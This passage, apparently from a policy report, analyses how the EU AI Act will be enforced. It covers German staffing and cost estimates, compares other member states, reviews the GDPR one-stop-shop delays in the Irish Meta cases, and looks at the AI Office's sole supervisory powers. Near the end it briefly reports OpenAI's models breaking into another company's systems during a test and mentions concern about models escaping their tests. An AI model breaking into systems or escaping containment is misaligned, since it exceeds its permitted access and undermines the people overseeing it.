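| Federal Office for Information Security | 13 | €2.5 million | Cybersecurity, approval of outside assessors | Schäfer and colleagues, June 2026 |
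| ZITiS, an IT agency for the security services | 8 | €1.5 million | Advice on AI in policing and security | Schäfer and colleagues, June 2026 |
| Federal Institute for Occupational Safety and Health | 5, from 2027 | €1.0 million | Passing notices to the Commission and other countries | Schäfer and colleagues, June 2026 |
| Federal data protection commissioner | 4.6 | €1.0 million | Coordination with the Network Agency | Bundesregierung, March 2026 |
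| Federal Anti-Discrimination Agency | 2.5 | €0.2 million, working time only | Cooperation with the authorities | Bundesregierung, March 2026 |
| The 16 states | about 230 | €33.1 million | Mostly checks on regulated products | Bundesregierung, March 2026 |

The federal posts total about 98. Officially, the law costs the federal level €16.3 million a year and the states €33.1 million, or €49.4 million in all. The federal rows of the table add up to more than €16.3 million because the official figure leaves out most overheads.

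The Network Agency's €13.1 million consists of about €6.6 million for staff and their workplaces and €6.5 million for running costs, mainly IT, the test environment and a link to the EU database. The agency is also due to get €7 million in one-off funding by 2030, of which parliament added €4 million.

All of these figures are estimates of need, not counts of staff in post. The law creates no posts, so each ministry has to find the posts and the money in its own budget, with the details settled in yearly budget negotiations. There is no public count of how many of the 45 posts the agency has filled. The government also warned that its estimates were uncertain and might need correcting later.

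Probably little of the states' figure will go to overseeing Annex III systems, though the total looks generous. The government attributes most of it, €26.1 million, to existing product inspectorates that will now also have to check AI in the goods they monitor, such as technical devices and farm products. It extrapolated the sum from a survey of states that carry out 76.5% of all state-level market surveillance. The law also makes the states responsible for AI used by their own public bodies, which include most German police forces, schools and universities, but the government's explanation of the €26.1 million doesn't mention that work.

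### What the 45 posts are for

The Network Agency does much more under the Act than look for breaches. The government estimated the working time for each task in minutes, and in its figures for other agencies, one post equals 96,000 minutes (1,600 hours) a year. On that basis, the 43 posts in the original bill divide as follows.

| Task at the Federal Network Agency | Posts |
|---|---|
| Market surveillance | 17.8 |
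| Handling and forwarding complaints | 5.8 |
| Supervising tests of high-risk systems in real conditions | 5.8 |
| Coordination centre for other authorities | 4.0 |
| Supervision in the test environment | 3.3 |
| Information, training and other help for companies | 1.9 |
| Contact point for the EU and the public | 1.8 |
| Fines | 1.7 |
| Approval of outside assessors | 1.0 |

These figures add up to the total for specialist and support posts, so each seems to include some support staff. If the agency spreads its support staff evenly, about 14 of the 17.8 market surveillance posts are for specialists. These specialists have to enforce the bans and the transparency rules as well as the high-risk rules, and they also work for a separate chamber that supervises AI in policing, migration and the courts.

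The two posts that parliament added may not help much, because parliament also gave the agency more work. The agency must now supervise insurance and investment brokers, keep a register of high-risk systems in critical infrastructure, and prepare training and guidance on inspections for other authorities.

If the agency is short of people, its own searches for misclassified systems are the easiest task to put off, because they have no deadline and no company or complainant is waiting for the result. By contrast, companies that want to test a high-risk system in real conditions must submit a plan, and Germany's final implementing law, the *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026), treats the plan as approved if the agency doesn't respond within 30 days. Complaints also arrive whether or not staff have time for them.

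The test environment, which the Act calls a regulatory sandbox, lets companies develop AI under an authority's supervision. In the original bill, it accounts for 3.3 posts and €2.2 million of the €6.3 million in running costs. It could help a little with detection, since companies in it will ask early whether their system is high-risk. But a company that wants to avoid the high-risk rules is unlikely to join.

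None of the staffing figures is based on a count of AI systems. Federal agencies struggled to estimate the work because they had nothing comparable to go by, so the government often entered it as a single yearly "case". It argued that a figure for a typical case would be falsely precise, which was probably right in early 2026. But this approach means nobody has checked whether 14 specialists are enough for the number of AI systems on the German market.

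### Special rules for public bodies

The law gives the finance ministry a say in cases against its own authorities. If the Network Agency has reason to believe that a federal finance authority is breaking the AI Act with software it uses to administer taxes, the agency may act only with the ministry's agreement. The agency can set the ministry a reasonable deadline, and if the two don't agree in time, the ministry takes over the case. This rule was already in the March bill, and parliament extended it to a pension institution for public employees.

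The government argues that AI supervision must not breach tax secrecy or interfere with the tax authorities' work, which the German constitution regulates separately. Even so, the ministry could end up deciding whether its own subordinates had misclassified a system. This matters for systems like the risk model in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The rule's reach is limited, however, because German local tax offices belong to the states, and state authorities supervise them.

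Germany has also exempted public bodies from fines. An authority that finds a public body has broken the Act can still order it to correct or stop using the system, but must first tell the body's supervisor and give the supervisor a chance to comment. It can skip that step in urgent cases, unless the body is a law enforcement authority.

A three-member chamber of the Network Agency, made up of the agency's president and vice-presidents, will supervise AI in policing, migration and justice. The chamber takes no instructions from the government and reports to parliament every year. Its first report, covering 2026, is due by 31 March 2027 and could give the first official figure for how many people do this work.

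Public bodies can also ask the agency whether a particular system is high-risk. The ministry responsible has to pay for the advice and the staff posts, and the agency publishes the main reasons for its answer. The agency may later have to investigate a system it once described as exempt, which would be awkward. But the published reasons would give other authorities and providers worked examples of classification, which they badly need.

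In Germany, a private provider that claims the Article 6(3) exemption without documenting or registering it seems to risk no fine for that alone, provided the exemption applies. Germany had to set its own fines for breaches outside the Act's standard scale, and it chose a maximum of €50,000 for a list of such breaches. The list includes skipping a fundamental rights impact assessment and refusing an explanation to an affected person, but not failing to document or register the exemption.

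By the end of January 2028, 18 months after the law takes effect, the government must review how well the supervision works. The Annex III rules will have applied for only eight weeks by then. A second review, due by July 2029, must consider what the authorities think of their money, technology and staff. It will be the first to draw on real experience of high-risk systems.

### How other countries compare

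The trackers record which authorities exist but not how many people work there, and there is no reliable staff total for other countries to compare with Germany's. Those countries' laws and bills do show whether a government has created a new body or given the work to an existing one.

| Country | Who supervises | New or existing body | Legal status in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | AI supervisory agency AESIA, with sector authorities | New, founded in 2023 | Draft law pending |
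| Netherlands | Ten sector authorities, coordinated by the data protection authority and the digital infrastructure inspectorate | Existing | Draft law published in April 2026 |
| Ireland | 15 authorities | Existing, with a new AI office planned to coordinate them | In force |
| Italy | National Cybersecurity Agency | Existing | In force since October 2025 |
| France | Existing sector authorities, coordinated by the consumer protection and anti-fraud directorate | Existing | Bill pending |
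| Finland | Several sector authorities, with the transport and communications agency as contact point | Existing | In force since January 2026 |
| Cyprus | Commissioner of Communications | Existing | In force |

The details in the table come from the Future of Life Institute. Of the seven countries, only Spain has an agency founded specifically to supervise AI. That agency's resources are easier to judge from outside because its whole budget goes to AI. The total headcount of a body such as the French consumer protection directorate doesn't show its capacity to supervise AI, because most of its inspectors will go on checking food, prices and shops. A reader of its annual report could not tell how many hours went to AI.

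Designating an authority doesn't guarantee it new money. Italy was the first member state to pass a national AI law, but the law requires the administrations involved to apply it almost entirely with the staff and money they already have. The National Cybersecurity Agency could still move people to AI supervision, but that would leave fewer for its other work. Germany took nine months longer to pass its law but attached a cost estimate to it.

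When the European Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it expected supervision to take between 1 and 25 full-time staff per member state, depending on what structures already existed. The Network Agency's 45 posts are nearly twice the upper end, and the federal total of 98 is about four times as high. The Commission was probably too optimistic, and Germany is probably also counting work that the Commission left out. The German figures include posts for a test environment, a coordination centre and much cybersecurity work, and Germany is the largest member state. But even the 17.8 posts for market surveillance at one agency amount to most of the Commission's maximum for the whole country.

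The low end of the Commission's 2021 estimate is more worrying for smaller countries. A government that relied on it could give its authority two or three people and consider Article 70 satisfied. A team of that size could answer letters and join EU meetings but would struggle to run a single investigation against a company with good lawyers. Some of the work also doesn't depend on population. Malta needs to understand the Article 6(3) exemption as well as Germany does, and providers sell the same software in both countries.

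### Skills and pay

Hiring may be harder than getting posts approved. The German government expects a shortage of AI specialists. It plans for the coordination centre at the Network Agency to use outside experts, because the centre's own staff often have broad knowledge but not specialist knowledge of particular areas of AI. The government hopes to need fewer outside experts once the agency has built up its own expertise. The law also lets authorities hire private helpers for technical work and call on the EU's scientific panel, which has up to 60 independent experts for all 27 countries.

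Pay limits whom the authorities can attract. The government put the cost of an official in the highest career grade, which normally requires a master's degree, at €67.60 an hour, or about €108,000 a year for a full post, including salary and the employer's other costs. Large technology companies often pay experienced machine-learning engineers far more. The AI Office recruits from the same limited pool. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), and its safety unit had about 40 in October (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

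The German estimates also show an uneven spread of the most qualified officials. Officials in the highest grade account for 99% of market surveillance hours at BaFin, 73% at the Network Agency and 14% in the states. A bank's credit-scoring model will therefore probably be inspected by a better-qualified official than software a state school uses to assess pupils, although both can be high-risk.

The shortage should hurt the search for misclassified systems less than it hurts other work under the Act. To check whether a high-risk system is accurate, robust and secure, an authority needs people who can test models and examine training data. Classifying a system seldom requires those skills, because a lawyer with some technical training can usually do it using the manuals and a test account. Governments also find lawyers easier to hire than machine-learning engineers. In the difficult cases,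 where a provider disputes how far its system's output influences decisions, the authority may need both kinds of expert.

Software can do some of the work of the missing staff. The German government wants authorities to automate their processes with AI where that is technically possible and makes economic sense. Screening product pages with a language model would fit that plan, but the bill's estimates don't quantify any savings.

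### The case for existing regulators

Most governments have given the work to regulators they already had, and *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found the same preference in the 14 national plans that were public in July 2025. The German government chose existing regulators after deciding that a single authority for all AI systems would take too long to set up. It also rejected leaving everything to the states, because companies need the Act applied in the same way throughout the country. When existing product authorities do the work, manufacturers don't have to deal with a second regulator, and inspectors who already know medical devices or toys can judge what an AI component does in them.

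The government also explained why it didn't give the data protection commissioner oversight of AI in policing, migration and justice. It argued that data protection authorities focus on fundamental rights and have no experience of product regulation. It also argued that two regulators might interpret the Act differently and would compete for the same scarce specialists.

The last argument is the strongest, but Germany's law weakens it. The Network Agency, BaFin, the product inspectorates and the state authorities for public bodies will all need people who understand AI, and they will compete for them too. Experience is also partly an argument for the commissioner. Whether an Annex III system is exempt often depends on whether it profiles people, which the commissioner's staff assess every day and the Network Agency's staff will have to learn to assess.

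A new agency such as Spain's has to hire everyone from scratch, and for years it will know less than a financial regulator about how banks actually decide on loans. But its staff have no older duties to turn to instead. The Network Agency, by contrast, is also due to enforce the EU's Data Act and part of the Data Governance Act, and an official with several laws to enforce will tend to start with the one that produces the most complaints.

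Because expertise in Germany is spread across its authorities, a coordination centre is supposed to help all of them with difficult cases. The government's bill provided four posts for the centre.

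## What did the lead-authority system do to data protection enforcement?

Data protection authorities have enforced the GDPR for more than eight years. When a company operates in several EU countries, the law puts one national authority in charge. The largest cases therefore went to two small countries, Ireland and Luxembourg, where many took years to decide. In most of these cases, the regulators had known about the disputed practice from the start.

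### How a cross-border case proceeds

Lawyers call this arrangement the one-stop shop. A company answers mainly to its lead authority, the regulator in the country of its "main establishment". This is normally its central administration in the EU, but if another EU office decides how the company uses personal data and has the power to carry out those decisions, that office counts instead. Which regulator leads therefore depends on how the company organises itself.

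An authority in another country becomes a "concerned" authority if the company's conduct substantially affects people there or if the authority has received a complaint. Someone in Vienna can complain to the Austrian authority about a company based in Dublin. The Austrian authority passes the complaint to the Irish authority and remains the person's contact.

The lead authority investigates, writes a draft decision and sends it to the concerned authorities. They have four weeks to raise a "relevant and reasoned objection", for example that the draft overlooks a breach. Silence counts as agreement. If the lead authority accepts an objection, it circulates a revised draft, and the others have two weeks to respond.

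If the lead authority rejects an objection, it must refer the dispute to the EDPB, a board of national authorities in which each country has one vote. The Board needs a two-thirds majority and normally has one month to decide, or two in complex cases. After that, a simple majority is enough. The Board's decision binds the lead authority, which then has a month to issue the final decision.

The GDPR sets deadlines of weeks or months for almost every step after the lead authority submits its draft decision. For the investigation before that, it requires only that the lead authority submit the draft "without delay". It also sets no limit on how long the authorities can negotiate over objections before the lead authority refers the dispute to the Board.

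### Why the cases went to Ireland and Luxembourg

Low corporate taxes and an English-speaking workforce attracted Google, Meta, Apple, Microsoft, TikTok and X to Ireland, where they have their main EU establishments. Amazon and PayPal chose Luxembourg. According to the Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the Irish regulator has received 2,189 cross-border complaints since 2018 and was the lead authority for 1,927 of them (88%). Two-thirds of those 1,927 came from people who had complained to an authority in another country.

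An early case against Google shows how much the main establishment matters. In May 2018 noyb and La Quadrature du Net complained to the French regulator, the CNIL, about how Google obtained consent for personalised advertising. The CNIL found that Google's Irish office did not yet have the power to make the relevant decisions, so Google had no lead authority and the CNIL could act alone. It fined Google €50 million within eight months, in January 2019. Google then transferred responsibility for its European users' data to Ireland, and later cases of this kind went to Dublin.

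Luxembourg's best-known case also began in May 2018, when La Quadrature du Net complained about Amazon's advertising on behalf of about 10,000 people. The Luxembourg authority fined Amazon €746 million in July 2021. The public learned of the fine from Amazon's financial report, because Luxembourg's secrecy rules kept the regulator from publishing its decision. A first-instance court rejected Amazon's challenge in March 2025, almost seven years after the complaint.

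### Facebook's terms of service

On the day the GDPR took effect, noyb also filed complaints against Facebook and Instagram on behalf of an Austrian and a Belgian user. The parent company, now called Meta, had just changed its terms. It had relied on users' consent to process their data for personalised advertising, but now argued that advertising was part of its contract with them. Anyone who refused the new terms had to leave. The complainants called this "forced consent".

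| Date | Step in the Facebook case |
|---|---|
| 25 May 2018 | The Austrian user complains |
| 30 May 2018 | The Austrian authority refers the complaint to Ireland |
| 20 August 2018 | The Irish regulator opens an inquiry |
| October 2021 | It sends a draft decision to the other authorities |
| 5 December 2022 | The EDPB settles the dispute |
| 31 December 2022 | The Irish regulator adopts its final decision |

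The draft found that Meta had not told users clearly which legal basis it relied on, but accepted the contract argument in principle. The Data Protection Commission's *Inquiry into Meta Platforms Ireland Limited* explains that personalised advertising was central to the bargain between Facebook and its users. Ten of the 47 concerned authorities (the German states have their own) objected to this and other parts of the draft. The Board agreed with them about the contract and ruled that Meta could not use it to justify behavioural advertising.

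The Irish regulator had proposed a fine of €28 million to €36 million for Facebook, according to The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission increases Meta fines to €390m after European ruling* (2023). The final fine was €210 million, with another €180 million for Instagram. The review by other authorities added time, but without it the final decision would have approved the practice the complainants had objected to.

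The case took four years and seven months, including 40 months before the other authorities had a draft to object to. The legal question was difficult, but the facts were not hard to establish. The Data Protection Commission (2023) describes the essential facts as "simple and not in dispute", and the regulator had known since the first week what Meta was doing and to whom.

The decision did not end the practice. In April 2023 Meta switched to another legal basis, its own "legitimate interests". Norway's authority temporarily banned the advertising that July under the GDPR's emergency procedure, which lets a concerned authority act in its own country for up to three months. The Board made the ban Europe-wide in October. In November 2023, five and a half years after the complaint, Meta began offering users a choice between consenting and paying for a version without advertising.

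### What the critics counted

Other authorities were complaining about Ireland long before the Facebook decision. In March 2021 Ulrich Kelber, then Germany's federal data protection commissioner, wrote that the Irish regulator had closed none of the more than 50 complaints about WhatsApp that his office had sent it. In May 2021 the European Parliament asked the Commission to take Ireland to court for failing to enforce the GDPR, but the Commission did not.

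The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a human rights group in Dublin, calculated in September 2021 that 98% of the major cross-border cases referred to Ireland remained unresolved. It added that Spain's authority produced ten times as many draft decisions as Ireland's on a smaller budget. The group also complained to the European Ombudsman that the European Commission was not monitoring Ireland properly. In early 2023, the Commission agreed to ask every authority every two months for an update on its large cross-border cases.

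The Irish regulator disputed how its critics counted. Counting draft decisions makes settled complaints look unresolved, and Ireland settles most of its complaints. By the end of 2025 it had concluded 1,519 of the 1,927 cross-border complaints for which it was the lead authority, or 79%.

The regulator's own figures for 2025 also show why critics are unimpressed. It concluded 208 cross-border complaints and received 315 new ones, so the backlog grew. Of the concluded complaints, 163 ended in an amicable resolution between the company and the complainant, and only six ended in a formal decision.

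In an amicable resolution, the company usually gives the complainant what they asked for, such as a copy of their data, and the regulator makes no finding that the company broke the law. This suits someone who wants their own data, but it is a poor result if the company treats thousands of other users the same way, because nobody has established whether the practice is legal.

McCann FitzGerald's *EDPB 2025 Annual Report* gives the EDPB's 2025 figures for all of Europe, which include 414 cross-border cases and 1,299 one-stop-shop procedures. One case can cover many complaints, so these totals can't be compared directly with the 315 Irish complaints. The authorities have since started a joint project to count their work in the same way.

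### Billions in fines, little of it paid

The Irish regulator's fines are the strongest evidence against the charge that it is lenient. It has imposed €4.04 billion since 2018, more than any other authority. By January 2025 it had imposed €3.5 billion of the almost €6 billion in fines across Europe, according to The Irish Times' *Data protection watchdogs impose €1.2bn in fines in 2024* (2025).

The other authorities deserve part of the credit for that total. They made Ireland raise its Facebook and Instagram fines, and raise its WhatsApp fine from a proposed maximum of €50 million to €225 million. Ireland proposed no fine for Meta's data transfers to the United States, but the Board required one, which came to €1.2 billion. Together these interventions added about €1.7 billion, or two-fifths of the total. Ireland has recently needed less pressure. In April 2025 it fined TikTok €530 million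 over staff in China with access to European users' data, and the other authorities agreed.

The companies have paid very little of this money. Ireland can collect a fine only after a court confirms it, and an appeal blocks collection until the court hears it. The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission owed more than €4 billion in fines* (2026) puts the amount collected over six years at about €20 million, or 0.5%. The table combines the article's figures with the regulator's staff numbers.

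| Year | Staff at year-end | Fines imposed | Collected by January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 196 | just over €1 billion | €17 million |
| 2023 | 213 | €1.55 billion | €815,000 |
| 2024 | 251 | €652 million | €582,500 |
| 2025 | 295 | €531 million | €125,000 |

The only 2025 fine collected was paid by a public education board in Dublin, which accepted the findings and did not contest the fine in court. The regulator considers none of the outstanding fines uncollectable.

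Many of them depend on a dispute over the WhatsApp fine. The Irish regulator opened that inquiry in December 2018, sent round a draft in December 2020 and announced the fine in September 2021. WhatsApp asked the EU's General Court to annul the European Data Protection Board's decision behind the fine, and the court refused to hear the case in December 2022. In February 2026 the Court of Justice of the European Union overturned that refusal in *WhatsApp Ireland v European Data Protection Board* and sent the case back, so the General Court must now consider for the first time whether WhatsApp broke the law.

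Irish courts are still deciding what an appeal may cover. LinkedIn has appealed against a €310 million fine, and in December 2025 the High Court heard arguments on how closely judges should review the regulator's findings and whether a company can introduce new evidence. Courts can also suspend a regulator's order until they have heard the appeal. In November 2025 the High Court did this for an order that TikTok stop transferring data to China, after TikTok argued that compliance would cost billions.

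Companies sometimes sue before the regulator makes a final decision. In 2018 a user asked Meta for data that its download tools left out. The regulator issued a preliminary draft decision on the user's complaint in October 2025, and Meta challenged it in court in December.

### Did more money produce more decisions?

The Irish regulator had about 110 staff and a budget of €11.7 million in 2018. By the end of 2025 it had 295 staff, and its budget for that year was €29.1 million. Its staff grew by half in the last three of those years.

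Output grew too, mostly in smaller matters. In 2025 staff numbers rose by 18%, while concluded complaints rose by 9% and concluded cross-border complaints by 43%. Complaints that reached the formal handling stage rose by 27%, so the workload grew as well. The regulator issued ten final decisions that year, four of them in large inquiries, and still had 87 statutory inquiries open. Since a large inquiry can easily take three or four years, staff hired in 2024 and 2025 may not affect the number of large decisions before 2027.

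Some purely Irish cases have been as slow as the cross-border ones, although no other authority had a say in them. The Dublin education board reported a data breach in November 2018, and the regulator issued its decision in June 2025, six years and seven months later. That is two years longer than the Facebook case took. After a ransomware attack on a hospital laboratory system in Tullamore, the regulator opened an inquiry in October 2019, finished its reports in March 2021, and did not produce a draft decision until December 2025.

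The one-stop shop can't have caused those delays directly. The large technology cases may still have contributed by occupying the most experienced lawyers and investigators, leaving them less time for hospitals and schools. The regulator says it prioritizes work that benefits the most people, so a small breach at an education board would rank well below a case against Facebook.

Other countries have also had long delays. noyb complained to the Austrian authority about Spotify's handling of access requests in January 2019, and the case passed to Sweden, where Spotify is based. The Swedish authority fined Spotify in June 2023, after noyb had gone to court to make it act.

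Authorities across Europe still blame a shortage of resources. In 2022 a large majority told the EDPB that they had too few staff and too little money. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights interviewed 70 people from the authorities of all 27 member states in 2022 and 2023. It found that gaps in staff and funding had not narrowed enough in 10 to 15 years. Their authorities also lacked investigative tools and research capacity. Newer authorities and those in small countries were generally worse off.

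These views come from people who would benefit from larger budgets, and the agency did not check their statements. They fit the evidence in one respect, since an authority without technical staff can't examine a complicated system however long it takes. But the European Commission's 2024 review of the GDPR found that nearly every authority had gained staff and money since 2020. If resources were the main obstacle, the oldest cases should have moved faster than they did.

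More money seems to have helped authorities close routine complaints. It has helped less with large cases, where the time went into investigating and drafting, and almost not at all with collecting fines, which depends on the courts. The Spanish comparison supports this, though it makes Spain look somewhat better than it should, because most Spanish cases involve smaller companies that are less likely to spend years in court over a fine.

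### The procedural regulation of 2025

The EU has tried to fix the delays with deadlines. Regulation (EU) 2025/2518, which sets common rules for cross-border GDPR cases, has been in force since 1 January 2026 but applies only from 2 April 2027, according to Arthur Cox's *Cross border processing complaints* (2025). It covers complaints lodged and investigations opened after that date. It does not cover purely national cases, as Matheson's *New era for cross border GDPR enforcement* points out, or the 53 cross-border inquiries that Ireland had open at the end of 2025.

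Authorities will have 15 months for an ordinary case, with one extension of up to 12 months if it is complex. A simplified procedure for straightforward cases has a 12-month limit. The lead authority must also send the others an early summary of the key issues, so that they can raise disagreements before it spends years on a draft. Mondaq's *Enhancing GDPR enforcement* predicts that this will reduce conflict and delay. That is plausible, since the authorities in the Facebook case disagreed over one question of law that they could have discussed in 2018.

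The Facebook case took 40 months to reach a draft, compared with a new maximum of 27. The improvement is modest, because a complex complaint lodged in April 2027 could lawfully remain open until July 2029, and the company could then appeal.

During the negotiations noyb warned that the regulation would make procedures more complicated, and possibly slower, and would favour companies over complainants. It said it might ask the EU courts to annul the regulation. noyb has a point about complexity, since every additional procedural right gives a company's lawyers something else to dispute. But the old rules set no fixed time limit for investigations, and complainants can enforce a fixed deadline more easily than a requirement to act "without delay". Going to court can be expensive. In January 2025 noyb withdrew an Irish case over parts of its complaints that the regulator had allegedly not investigated,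 and had to contribute to the regulator's costs.

The regulation also lets authorities close a complaint early if the alleged breach has stopped, unless the complainant objects. Mondaq's *Looking forward to GDPR enforcement* presents this as a quick way to settle simple cases. Early closure will shorten the queue, but authorities may never rule on whether a company that stopped in time broke the law.

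### Slow decisions and hidden breaches

Most of the delays concerned practices that anybody could see. Facebook showed its new terms to every user, and WhatsApp's privacy notice was public. Extra inspectors searching for breaches would not have sped up those decisions, and the new deadlines won't help an authority find a breach that nobody has reported.

Delay still reduces the number of breaches an authority confirms each year, and old cases occupy staff who could be looking for new ones.

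Hidden breaches are harder to assess because they enter the statistics only once somebody finds them. For example, when the Irish regulator investigated TikTok's data transfers to China, TikTok said that staff in China could view European users' data remotely but that it stored none of the data on servers there. In April 2025, more than three years into the inquiry, TikTok admitted that this was wrong and that it had discovered some European data on Chinese servers in February. The regulator learned about the servers from this admission and opened a second inquiry in July.

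Journalists and whistleblowers uncovered other hidden practices in the same year. In September 2025 the Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported that an unnamed company was selling precise location data from people's phones. The regulator identified the company and, later that year, persuaded it to voluntarily suspend processing Irish users' location data. Whistleblowers' reports and a breach notification also led the regulator to carry out an unannounced inspection of a children's hospital in Dublin and, in August, to open a formal inquiry. Neither investigation had produced a decision by the end of the year.

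## Will AI supervision meet the same bottleneck?

Supervision of most Annex III systems will probably not meet the same bottleneck. The AI Act has no lead authority, so no single regulator can hold up everyone else's cases as Ireland's could under the GDPR's one-stop shop. Any market surveillance authority can generally act against a system available in its own country. The main exception is a group of systems, including ChatGPT, whose providers answer only to the AI Office in Brussels.

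### How a national order spreads

A national restriction can take effect before any other country has agreed to it. The other countries must then follow unless one of them, or the Commission, objects within three months of the notification.

If anyone objects, the Commission consults the authority and the company. It must decide within six months of the notification, according to Osborne Clarke's consolidated text. Then either all member states restrict the system or the first country withdraws its measure. For banned practices the limits are shorter, at 30 days for objections and 60 days for the Commission's decision.

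Under the GDPR, the authorities settle their disagreements before the company receives the decision, and in the Facebook case this took more than a year. The AI Act's time limits start only with the notification, so the evaluation before it could drag on as the Irish investigation of Facebook did. The important difference is that, under the AI Act, a slow investigation in one country doesn't stop another authority from running its own.

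The procedure has a gap because nobody reviews an order that the provider obeys. A small company might drop a feature across the EU rather than argue with an authority that has misread the exemption. The other countries would learn of the finding, but they would have no national restriction to object to.

### What only the home country can reach

A Spanish official can read a product page, open a test account and question recruiters in Spain without help from the provider's home country. That is often enough to show that a tool is misclassified. But the provider's internal emails, version history and developers are at its headquarters, and Spanish inspectors can't search an office in Dublin. They would need that evidence to prove deliberate evasion, or to show that an older tool has changed enough to lose its exemption from the new rules.

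Regulators in other EU countries can ask the Irish authority for information under Regulation 2019/1020 (European Union, 2024, consolidated text), but only after making every reasonable effort to get it themselves. The Irish authority then has 30 days to supply whatever information it considers relevant. If the two authorities can't agree on a language, each writes in its own and translates what it receives.

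The Irish authority can refuse if the Spanish one hasn't justified the request, or if answering would "substantially impair" its own work. The second ground is more worrying. If many providers settle in a few countries, as technology companies did under the GDPR, the authorities there could receive more requests than they can handle and lawfully turn some down. They can also refuse on this ground to take enforcement measures for another country, and the regulation sets no fixed deadline for those measures. Still, the Spanish authority keeps its case and can decide it on the evidence it has.

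Later authorities have an easier job than the first. They can use the first authority's evidence without further formalities, and once that authority has declared a product non-compliant, they must presume that it is, unless their own investigation showed the opposite.

This gives authorities a reason to wait for another to act. The first authority pays for the investigation and any lawsuit, and it may have to publicly withdraw its measure if the Commission disagrees. Member states can let their authorities reclaim the full cost from the company, but only if there is a breach. A team of two or three people will probably leave a well-known product to the German authority, which is sensible unless that authority is busy with other work.

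### The AI Office as sole supervisor

The original Act already gave the AI Office powers over systems that a company built on its own general-purpose model. The Omnibus made those powers exclusive, extended them to models and systems from the same corporate group, and added very large online platforms and search engines. The change has applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*. Uuk reports that ChatGPT qualifies on two grounds, because it runs on OpenAI's own models and the Commission has designated it a very large search engine.

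For systems built on the provider's own model, the table applies the Omnibus's exceptions to the eight areas of Annex III.

| Annex III area | Can the AI Office be the provider's only supervisor? |
|---|---|
| Biometrics | Yes, unless a police or border authority is the provider |
| Critical infrastructure | No |
| Education | Yes |
| Employment | Yes |
| Essential services, such as credit and public benefits | Yes, unless a financial institution provides the system for its financial services |
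| Law enforcement | Yes, unless a police authority is the provider |
| Migration and border control | Yes, unless a police or border authority is the provider |
| Justice and democratic processes | Only for democratic processes |

The Office could therefore supervise some providers in seven of the eight areas. The exception for police and border authorities refers to a paragraph about banks, apparently through careless drafting. The table is based on the assumption that legislators meant to exclude every system these authorities provide. The Omnibus lists no exceptions for systems inside very large platforms.

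The AI Office's share of all Annex III systems will probably be small, since few companies train their own general-purpose models. A startup that builds a CV-ranking tool on another company's model stays under its national authority, which can ask the Office for information about the model and should get it within 30 days. But the few companies that train models have very many customers, and employers are likely to repurpose these companies' assistants for recruitment. One decision about how OpenAI may advertise ChatGPT could affect more job applicants than dozens of national cases.

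A national authority that suspects such a provider can only ask the AI Office to act and wait up to four months for an answer. If the Office declines, it must give reasons, but the Act gives the other authorities no vote. In that respect the system is more centralised than the GDPR's, where the other regulators outvoted Ireland over Facebook.

Unlike Ireland, which was suspected of protecting its economy, the Office has no national economy to protect. But it belongs to the Commission, which has its own reasons to hesitate. Uuk summarises a September 2026 *New York Times* article, based on more than 20 interviews, reporting that the commissioners had not yet decided whether to regulate AI more strictly, given the possible economic and geopolitical harm.

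The Office has one tool that resembles Ireland's amicable resolutions. It can make a company's promises binding and close the case without ruling on whether the company broke the law. But it must publish these decisions, so national authorities will at least see what the company promised. It can also impose penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day a company withholds information the Office has formally demanded.

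Very large platforms already have to assess their risks under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, and the Omnibus makes those assessments the starting point for evaluating AI systems on those platforms. But the Omnibus's preamble, as adopted, allows officials to use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. According to Uuk, Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank interface has recommended that the Commission's DSA team and the AI Office connect their risk assessments.

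### Who would do the work in Brussels

Stan's figure of 36 people is for one unit of the AI Office, which evaluates AI models, but news reports in the summer of 2026 often gave it as the strength of the whole Office. AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), from a Czech technology site, presents the 36 as the supervisory team for the whole EU. The safety unit's staff of about 40 in October may or may not include the same people. McNeil's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reports that the Office was also adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. Adding these numbers together would probably count some people twice.

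Eight think tanks asked the Commission in an open letter to raise the number of staff to 160 by 2030, AI Founders reports. After OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems during a test, Axel Voss, the member of the European Parliament who criticised the Act's cost estimates, said that enforcement is "not on the level" he would like. The calls for more staff mostly concern dangers of that kind.

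Much of the AI Office's work so far has concerned general-purpose models. It sent its first formal requests for information to providers of these models on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. There is no public figure for how many of its staff will check Annex III classifications. An office concerned with models escaping from their tests may spend little time checking whether an assistant's advertising implies that it can be used in recruitment.

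The Omnibus requires "adequate resources" for the AI Office, "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure". The Office's funding will come from the EU's yearly budget, plus the costs it can reclaim from companies in breach. It can borrow experts from national authorities if they agree, but those authorities are short of them too.

### Two thousand authorities

The opposite danger is that too many regulators will interpret the Act differently. *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, by the law firm CMS, also counts 208 bodies that protect fundamental rights. Cabas Arráiz counted only 41 market surveillance authorities. CMS's count is higher largely because it includes regulators for 38 categories of products, among them the Greek recycling agency and a regional inspectorate in Madeira. Most of these will never examine a CV-ranking tool, so 41 is a better guide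 to Annex III, even if it is somewhat too low.

Even a few authorities can disagree. If a software company sells the same credit score to a German bank and a German online shop, BaFin, the financial regulator, supervises the bank's use and the Network Agency supervises the shop's. One might accept the provider's argument that the score only prepares a decision, while the other rejects it. The EU objection procedure seems designed for disagreements between countries, so the two agencies would have to settle this one under German rules.

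AI agents carry out a series of tasks with little supervision. A recruiter might ask one to find candidates, screen them and invite the best. *Regulating AI Agents* argues that agents complicate the division of responsibilities between national authorities and the AI Office, which could delay action.

Fragmentation is a bigger problem for honest providers than for detection. A company with a borderline product may get different answers to the same question from different authorities. Having several authorities helps detection, because one may catch a provider that another missed. The drawback is duplicated work, since five authorities may all examine the best-known recruitment tool and none of them the obscure ones.

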